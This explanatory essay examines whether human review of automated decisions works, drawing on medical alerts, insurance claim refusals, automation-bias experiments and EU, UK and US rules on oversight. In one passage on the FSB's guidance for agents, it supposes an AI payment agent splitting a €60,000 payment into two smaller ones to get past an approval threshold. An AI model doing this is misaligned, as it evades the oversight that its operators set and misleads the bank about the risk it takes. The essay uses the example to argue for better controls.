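Advice from software can fail even when a doctor makes every decision. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat early. To detect it, hundreds of American hospitals used an alert from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the alert on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the alert missed 1,709 (67 percent).

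The alert also went off in 6,971 stays, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. Clinicians had already begun timely treatment for many of those who did, so the alert caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom they had not treated promptly, about one for every 38 stays in which it went off. Doctors who get that many false alarms are likely to start ignoring the alert.

The test covered an older version of Epic's alert. In 2022 Epic released a new version and advised hospitals to adjust it to their own patients before using it. The old version had treated a doctor's order for antibiotics as a warning sign, so it sometimes "predicted" sepsis that the doctor already suspected. The new version relied less on such orders. In 2024 the FDA authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by the company Prenosis. To know whether its own alert works, a hospital still has to test it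 on its own patients, as Michigan did.

### Software that a doctor can check

Whether software like this needs the FDA's permission depends partly on whether a doctor can check its advice. Under a 2016 law, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart rhythms, and it must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and some test results. It must also make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each one independently rather than rely mainly on the software.

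The FDA published new guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January 2026. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras, presented it in March in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). They explain that doctors are more prone to automation bias in an emergency, when they don't have time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth condition. Their examples show how a small change can determine whether software meets the conditions.

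| What the software does | The FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and recommends a diagnosis | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Produces the findings from the image itself | Regulates it as a device |
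| Sounds an alarm for stroke or sepsis | Regulates it as a device |

The heart-risk estimate and the radiology summary are the main changes. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, said in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the FDA would previously have regulated both. The agency used to object to software that gave a single answer instead of several options, but it now intends to allow this if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Lotter said this "opens the door for many LLM use cases", meaning products built on large language models, but warned that doctors might not catch a wrong recommendation.

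Lotter's worry relates to a weakness in the rule, which lets a company avoid the FDA's review because a doctor could check its software, even if most doctors are too busy to do so. To meet the fourth condition, a company should describe in plain language how it built and tested the software, what data it used and what is unknown about the patient, but this doesn't give doctors time to use the information. In experiments, wrong suggestions from AI have misled even experienced radiologists.

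### Treatment can be more automatic than diagnosis

An implanted defibrillator treats patients without anyone approving each treatment. A doctor first identifies a patient at risk of a deadly heart rhythm and decides to implant the device. The device then measures the time between heartbeats, and if the heart beats too fast for too long, it delivers rapid electrical pulses or a shock. By then the patient may be unconscious and unable to give approval.

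Doctors choose the heart rate that triggers treatment, and their choice greatly affects patients. In the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, 1,500 patients received defibrillators with different settings. With conventional settings, which allowed treatment from 170 beats a minute, about 20 percent of patients received treatment they didn't need. When doctors set the devices to wait for 200 beats a minute, this fell to about 4 percent, and about half as many patients died.

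The defibrillators in railway stations and offices analyse the heart rhythm and recommend a shock if one is needed. On most models, a bystander has to press a button to give the shock. The bystander can choose not to press it, but the button works only when the machine has recommended a shock.

Automated insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes use a feedback loop like those in a chemical plant. In Control-IQ, a widely used system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes. Software then predicts the level half an hour ahead and adjusts the insulin, which makes 288 adjustments a day. If the predicted level is too low, the pump delivers less insulin or none. If it is too high, the pump delivers more, and it can add an extra dose up to once an hour. Users still have to enter their meals, because insulin acts too slowly for the pump to wait until glucose rises. They can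 also switch the automation off.

Sue Brown and colleagues tested the system in 2019 on 168 people aged 14 and over. Two thirds used it for six months, and the rest used a sensor and a pump without the automatic loop. The automated group's glucose was in the healthy range 61 percent of the time before the trial and 71 percent during it, while the other group stayed at 59 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 more hours a day in the healthy range.

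Insulin pumps can give doses unsupervised, while a radiologist still reads every mammogram in MASAI. One reason is that dosing errors show up sooner than missed cancers. If a pump gives too little insulin, the next few glucose readings will show it and the software can correct the dose, whereas a cancer missed at screening may go undetected for two years.

Feedback is also slow for prescription renewals, which Utah is trying to automate. In January 2026 the state announced a trial with Doctronic, whose AI can renew about 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed. The trial excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, such as strong painkillers. The patient answers questions about symptoms and side effects, and the system either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance to cover the system's mistakes. The system is built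 on language models, so it is closer to an AI agent than to the narrow software in a pump.

Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could issue them alone. They would probably catch a mistake that happened one time in twenty, but could miss rarer ones. Even if they found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level), or about 120 serious mistakes in 10,000 renewals.

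## Does a human reviewer change what the system decides?

In Utah, doctors were to check only an initial batch of the AI's prescription renewals. Many organisations go further and promise that a person will check every decision. The protection this gives depends on how long the reviewer has for each case, how many mistakes they catch and how many good decisions they make worse.

### The arithmetic of checking everything

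Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions a day and reviewers spend 30 seconds on each. The review takes about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. If 1 percent of the decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, they miss 50 errors a day and correct 50, with an average of 100 minutes of review per correction.

Reviewers also replace some correct decisions with wrong ones. Let *N* be the number of decisions, *e* the share the program gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly override. The number of wrong decisions left after review is

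*N*[*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*]

The table uses invented catch rates to show how the result changes.

| Time per case | Hours of review a day | Errors caught | Correct decisions overridden | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | none | none | 100 |
| 10 seconds | 28 | 20% | 0.1% | 90 |
| 30 seconds | 83 | 50% | 0.1% | 60 |
| 30 seconds | 83 | 50% | 1% | 149 |
| 2 minutes | 333 | 80% | 0.1% | 30 |

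If a program is wrong 1 percent of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, they still leave more errors than the program made by itself when they wrongly override 1 percent of its correct decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if *w*, the share of correct decisions wrongly overridden, is below *ec*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the program's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch. In this case, the limit is about one correct decision in 200. If the program were wrong 10 percent of the time, the limit would be about one in 18. A poor program is therefore much easier to improve by review than a good one.

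The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If refusing a valid insurance claim does ten times as much harm as paying an invalid one, people who review refusals can make up to ten times as many mistaken overrides as the formula allows before they do more harm than good.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors by deliberately giving them wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

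| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If reviewers caught errors in the 10,000 decisions at the rates in the right-hand column, even very experienced ones would miss more than half. The experiment's results probably don't carry over that directly, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would be likely to accept. The experiment also compared wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the drop may come from radiologists losing the help that correct advice gave them.

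Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without these false alarms, but in only 7 of 30 with them. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times. The experiment shows that experts can resist false alarms, but it had too few readers to show how often they do.

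Warning people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another review, cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays despite such a warning.

### Neglecting good advice

Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays with an AI program's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, with both or with neither. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists.

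The program was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. When they saw its estimates, their own moved about 18 percent closer to the program's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The program's estimates raised accuracy when they gave a very low probability of disease and lowered it when they gave an intermediate one.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the program's estimates too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. For example, if disease and health start out equally likely, a radiologist may notice a shadow that makes disease three times as likely as health. The program analyses the same shadow and also reports odds of three to one. A radiologist who treats these as separate pieces of evidence will multiply them and conclude that the odds are nine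 to one, a 90 percent chance of disease. But if both judgements rest entirely on the same shadow, the chance is still 75 percent.

The clinical history, which the program did not have, made the radiologists more accurate. An ideal combination of the program's estimate and a radiologist's judgement would have outperformed 86 percent of the radiologists. So the radiologists had something to add, but they generally failed to combine it with the program's advice.

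Dratsch's radiologists trusted the software too much, while Agarwal's trusted it too little. Although Dratsch's group saw a definite rating after ten correct ones in a row and Agarwal's saw a probability, neither group could reliably tell when to trust the advice. Telling staff to rely on the software more, or less, would correct one of these mistakes and worsen the other.

### People with AI against the better of the two

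In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled more than 100 experiments to compare people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. If results are normally distributed, the combination's average result would fall at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

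Combinations of people and AI tended to gain where people were better than the AI and lose where the AI was better. This counts against routine review, because organisations have most reason to automate a task when the software does it better than their staff.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a larger analysis, covering 420 papers on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that AI improved people's performance by 0.53 standard deviations, but that people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The new analysis left out simple predictive models and rule-based tools,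 so the 2024 one is better evidence about narrow systems.

"The better of the two" is a demanding standard. Researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, so any luck counts in its favour, and an organisation that has never tested its staff and software separately won't know which is better. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the averages are a poor guide to absurd outputs, like the $23 million textbook, which almost anyone would catch.

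### 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each

People in all these experiments had a real chance to look at the case. But in March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were refusing claims without opening the patient's file.

Cigna listed the tests and procedures it would pay for with each diagnosis. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared claims with the list and flagged any that didn't match. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

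Internal records showed that the doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 2,500 at 30 seconds a claim. One doctor refused 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

The reason was that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, which leaves little money to pay a doctor to read each file.

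Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor reviewed his records and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

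Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment of correctly coded claims, and that nobody loses care because the review takes place after treatment. In a lawsuit brought by patients in California, it also said that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. Cigna stated in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Software that checks claims against a list is a simple rule-based system, whatever it is called.

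Cigna's policies said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of that promise in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. Cigna could still fairly argue that, if the list was sound, reading the whole file would not have changed most of these decisions.

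The ruling came before any trial, so the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true. The judge also dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their tests. The patients could therefore win on how Cigna made its decisions without proving that any particular refusal was wrong. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the patients asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* of 24 August 2026 would give Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request.

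### How review can shift the blame

Some critics think promising human review can be worse than not promising it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that most evidence shows people can't do what the policies expect. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode software's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people.

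Green also argues that if officials believe a person will catch a tool's mistakes, they may adopt one they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When the tool fails, the blame falls on the caseworker who accepted its answer rather than the managers who chose it. Green concludes that if a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Human review sometimes improves decisions. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and the car-parts merchants' overrides raised profits on newer products. Green's proposal would let an agency use such a tool if it first justified the tool in writing, provided evidence that its form of human oversight works, and won public approval. This would delay useful tools as well as harmful ones, but the delay is easier to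 justify for software that will decide thousands of cases.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how an operator can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

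One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe that helped start the accident, but early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explanations that go no further than their mistakes.

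Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver had been streaming a television show and could have done more, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking.

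Reviewers who sign computer-generated refusals are in a similar position. One Cigna doctor signed Van Terheyden's refusal letter, which included nothing from the people who wrote the list.

### Better uses of a reviewer's time

Reviewers could check only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 70 of the day's 100 errors are in the 1,000 cases, a tenth of the total, where the program's confidence is lowest. If reviewers spend two minutes on each of those cases and catch 80 percent of the errors, they will correct 56 in about 33 hours, compared with 50 in 83 hours when they check all 10,000 cases for 30 seconds each. But nobody would see the other 30 errors, which are in cases where the program's confidence is higher.

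Fairly good evidence supports dividing the work this way. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most of their cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. The MASAI breast-screening trial showed that a form of sorting can work with real patients. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was only a correlation.

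Appeals are another form of selective review, in which the people affected choose the cases. In 2023 private Medicare insurers in the United States refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the refusals and won more than 80 percent of the appeals, so the insurers reversed about one refusal in ten. The figures include decisions made without software, and they don't measure how many of the other refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some of the sickest patients may be unable to.

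Random samples can reveal mistakes that the program makes with high confidence and that selective review misses. In the same 33 hours, reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 400 randomly chosen decisions. If they judged these correctly, they would find about four errors on a normal day and about 20 if the program's error rate rose to 5 percent. They would find ten or more errors on fewer than one day in 100 at the normal rate, but on almost every day at the higher rate. Sampling corrects very few decisions, but staff can use the results to decide when to stop the program.

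In a *blind second reading*, the reviewer decides without seeing the program's answer and so cannot defer to it. Suppose the program is wrong on 1 percent of yes-or-no decisions and the reviewer on 5 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 10,000 cases, they will disagree on about 590. The program will be wrong in 95 of these and the reviewer in 495, so someone still has to work out who is right in each case. In practice, both may find the same cases difficult and so share more errors. Blind reading also takes a lot of time. The radiologists in Agarwal's study took 2.79 minutes per patient on average, and at that speed 10,000 cases take 465 hours.

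A cheaper option is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the program's answer, but the evidence that this helps is weak. In one part of Agarwal's experiment, 35 radiologists assessed each X-ray without AI before they saw its estimate, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI flagged something they had missed. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Recording the first view doesn't prevent this deference, but it lets a hospital see how often it happens.

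### When review only records assent

Review is most likely to improve decisions when the reviewer has information the program lacks, as the radiologists did when they had a patient's clinical history. A reviewer who has only the program's inputs, and is worse at interpreting them, will mostly add delay and mistaken overrides. Even an expert can do little but agree when given a second or two per case, or a list of 711 warnings like the one the Citigroup trader clicked past.

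Employers can also deter staff from disagreeing with the system. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose software predicts how long patients will need rehabilitation. The company's target for 2023 was to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

An organisation can test whether its human reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the cases they review. Airport security staff face a similar test, in which software adds fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. An insurer could do the same with claims it knows to be valid, and count how many its doctors refuse.

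## What human review does the law require?

European data protection law can treat a decision as fully automated even if a person signed it. A regulator could treat refusals like Cigna's this way if doctors did sign them in 1.2 seconds without opening a file. But the rule covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to most of what trading, pricing and stock-ordering software does. The laws that cover trading systems and aircraft rely on limits, testing and a responsible person, and rarely require anyone to approve each action.

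### Decisions about individuals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Its Article 22 applies when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing them a mortgage. An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

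Article 22 therefore doesn't require a reviewer for every refusal. A bank that qualifies for one of the exceptions can refuse a thousand applicants automatically and review only the cases of those who object.

A program that buys 200 shares at $100.05 or one that orders 101 toys makes no decision about an identifiable person. A public fare is the same for everyone who searches at that moment. A fare based on a shopper's personal data would come closer to requiring human review, but it would still need to affect the shopper significantly. Guidance from EU data protection authorities gives the example of a price so high that it effectively bars someone from a product or service. An extra $40 on a plane ticket probably wouldn't be significant enough.

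The same guidance says a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, it was unclear whether Article 22 covered either company. SCHUFA's software only calculated the score, and the bank could say its own staff had made the lending decision. According to GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR’s ‘Automated Decision-Making’ Rules*, a German court asked whether calculating the score was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

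In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that it was, making the credit agency itself responsible for complying with Article 22. The law firm TLT gives two of the court's reasons. Banks refused applicants with poor scores "in almost all cases", and applicants could not otherwise have learned how the score worked, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it and the bank didn't know. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so a company must comply even if nobody objects.

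The judgment makes a low override rate legally risky. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. Staff at the first bank click "refuse" after a glance, while staff at the second read every file and usually agree with the score. The banks' refusal rates are identical, so the second bank would need other evidence that its review is real, such as how long its staff spent on each file and why they approved the other two in each 100.

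The same reasoning could apply outside lending. A European court might well find that naviHealth's staff drew strongly on predictions from the company's software, because they risked discipline for departing from them.

A later case concerned what companies must explain. *Explaining Credit Scores*, by Langenbucher and Bauer, describes how a phone company refused to extend an Austrian customer's contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people in her position must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and how. Giving the customer a complex formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell her how different her data would have had to be to change the result. That would also help her decide whether to appeal.

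### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Companies can now automate most significant decisions without any of the EU's three justifications. They must tell the people affected, let them respond, and give them a way to reach a human and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

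The Act requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person, but it sets no minimum time for review. A bank would struggle to show that a loan officer who clears four hundred files in a day is making the decisions. It would have a much stronger case if the officer spent ten minutes on each file and sometimes approved loans despite a poor score. Many cases will fall between these, and companies have a reason to call them human decisions because the safeguards then don't apply.

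The EU may also loosen its rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR, including Article 22, but the European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating the changes in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Overseeing a high-risk system

A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person genuinely make the decision, and the FDA exempts some medical software if a doctor can check its advice. The EU's AI Act, however, puts the strictest requirements on systems it calls *high-risk*, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of that category. Classification depends on the use the system's maker intends. The guidelines will not be strictly binding, but Simon,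 Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators.

Software can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task. In one of the Commission's examples, a program that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt, provided the official must also review the relevant information in the reports. In another, a program that flags benefit applications for an official to investigate is high-risk, because being flagged can delay an application or cause it to fail.

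Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, spot faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). These requirements cover information, competence and authority, but Article 14 doesn't mention the fourth condition for meaningful review, the time a reviewer needs.

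Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

None of these requirements apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A model already on sale by then can generally stay on sale without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly.

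### Is trading or airline pricing high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, doesn't include trading, airline pricing or stock ordering. The Commission's draft guidelines describe the list as exhaustive, so only a formal amendment could add them. The table shows how Article 22 and the AI Act apply to several kinds of system.

| System | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act's high-risk rules |
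|---|---|---|
| Share trade, public fare or stock order | No | Not on the list |
| Consumer credit score | Yes, if a lender draws strongly on it | From December 2027 |
| Private health insurer's check of claims | Yes, if nobody is meaningfully involved | Outside, under the Commission's examples |
| Allocating work by employees' behaviour | Yes, if automated and serious enough | From December 2027 |
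| Diagnostic software | Depends on whether the result counts as a decision | From August 2028, in most cases |
| Autopilot | No | Only through aviation law |

The list covers finance mainly through consumer credit scores and the pricing of life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, it does not cover software that decides whether to lend customers money for leveraged trading, because such credit is not an essential service.

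The Commission's examples also leave out software that checks health insurance claims, because the Commission treats paying a claim as different from pricing a policy. A European insurer could therefore use a system like Cigna's PxDx without meeting Article 14. PxDx might not even count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not ones that only follow rules people wrote. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies even to software that compares claims with a simple list.

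The list of high-risk systems covers software that monitors workers' performance or assigns them tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A European parcel company's routing program would probably not be covered if it ordered stops only by address and cost. If the company also used the data to rate drivers who left the route, the rating software would be high-risk.

### Safety components and medical devices

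AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or of certain infrastructure, including water, gas and electricity supplies. The 2026 amendment excludes software used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. AI that controls fire alarms in a large data centre could therefore be high-risk, while AI that only cuts cooling costs probably would not be.

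Aircraft, cars and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery come under their own safety laws instead. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules, but Article 14 doesn't apply directly to an autopilot. Aviation regulators can therefore require people to follow an automated system rather than override it, as they do when a TCAS instruction conflicts with a controller's.

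Most diagnostic software will be high-risk because EU law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Under Article 14, a hospital using software such as ChestLink would therefore need staff who can monitor it, overrule it and turn it off. The software could still report on normal X-rays without a radiologist reading them.

Article 14 may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to the part of the Act that leaves requirements to a product's own safety law, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The UK Government expects the EU to adopt the proposal in the second quarter of 2027, more than a year before Article 14 would start to apply to these devices.

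### Suspending a courier

Gig workers have some of the strongest rights to a human decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts were automated, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Those drivers had to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but the EU's Platform Work Directive now covers such cases directly. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

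The directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers, whether or not they are employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must normally reply within two weeks. Staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

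The directive usually wouldn't cover an ordinary employee in an Amazon warehouse, even if software set the pace of the work. It also sets no minimum time for a manager to spend on a suspension, so a platform could still have staff who issue suspensions all day with little scrutiny.

A platform that suspends 50 couriers a day can review each suspension properly, since four reviewers would have half an hour for each case. In high-speed trading, requiring a person to approve each order would effectively ban it, so the rules rely on tests and limits. These protect the market from a runaway program, but they don't give an individual anyone to appeal to.

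### Approval that depends on risk

Financial regulators are considering a compromise for AI agents in which people approve only the riskier actions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. How closely people oversee a system should depend on how important and risky the task is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The guidance lists 12 practices, none of which is legally binding.

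According to TechCentral (2026), a June draft gave financial transactions above a certain value as an example of actions that need approval. Suppose a bank's agent makes 10,000 payments a day, and 100 of them exceed €50,000. If each check takes five minutes, checking those 100 takes a little over eight hours, while checking all 10,000 would take more than 800.

But an agent told to pay suppliers quickly might get around a simple threshold by splitting a €60,000 payment, which would have to wait, into two of €30,000 that go through immediately. The bank would also need to limit the total each recipient can get in a day, much as ESMA expects trading firms to check a whole order as well as its pieces.

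The FSB seems to have had this sort of unexpected behaviour in mind. Its June draft suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the final version dropped the idea and warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". Agents can also change when they are given new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A trigger that once worked may therefore miss new risks later.

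### A reviewer or a responsible person?

Some regulators doubt that human approval should be the main safeguard. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Breeden expressed similar doubts about having humans approve everything agents do.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also record members from banks and technology companies observing that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, but that this "may not be practical in all contexts". They suggested more testing, including war games in which staff try to anticipate how a system could go wrong. These were members' views rather than the Bank's policy, and firms that would have to pay for reviewers have an interest in alternatives.

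The UK can hold individual managers accountable without having them approve each decision. Under its Senior Managers Regime, banks and many other financial firms must record which senior manager is responsible for each important area. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike the operators in Elish's examples, a senior manager usually has the power to change the limits, hire more staff or stop using the software. But penalising the manager does little to help someone who was wrongly refused a loan, unless the bank must also reconsider the refusal.

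The FCA's Mills Review, which began in January 2026, considered this question of accountability as part of a broader review of how AI could change retail financial services, so it is more relevant to loans and insurance than to high-frequency trading. It is hard to decide which steps are reasonable. For example, a manager might thoroughly test a supplier's lending agent in March, but the agent might start refusing good applicants after the supplier updates the underlying model in June. Regulators would have to decide whether the manager should have tested it again, and whether the bank should have bought a system that the supplier could change without the bank's agreement.

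## Could people take over if the systems stopped?

A senior manager may have the authority to turn off a bank's lending software but hesitate to do so if nobody at the bank can still assess a loan. Dependence on a system can therefore weaken people's power to stop it, but dependence isn't the same as control. A hospital depends on electricity, which makes no decisions, while a spam filter makes hundreds of decisions a day and its owner could manage without it.

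Kurzweil said the economy would grind to a halt if every AI system stopped, which is a claim about dependence. Nobody has ever turned them all off, but three large outages show what people could and couldn't do when one important system failed.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

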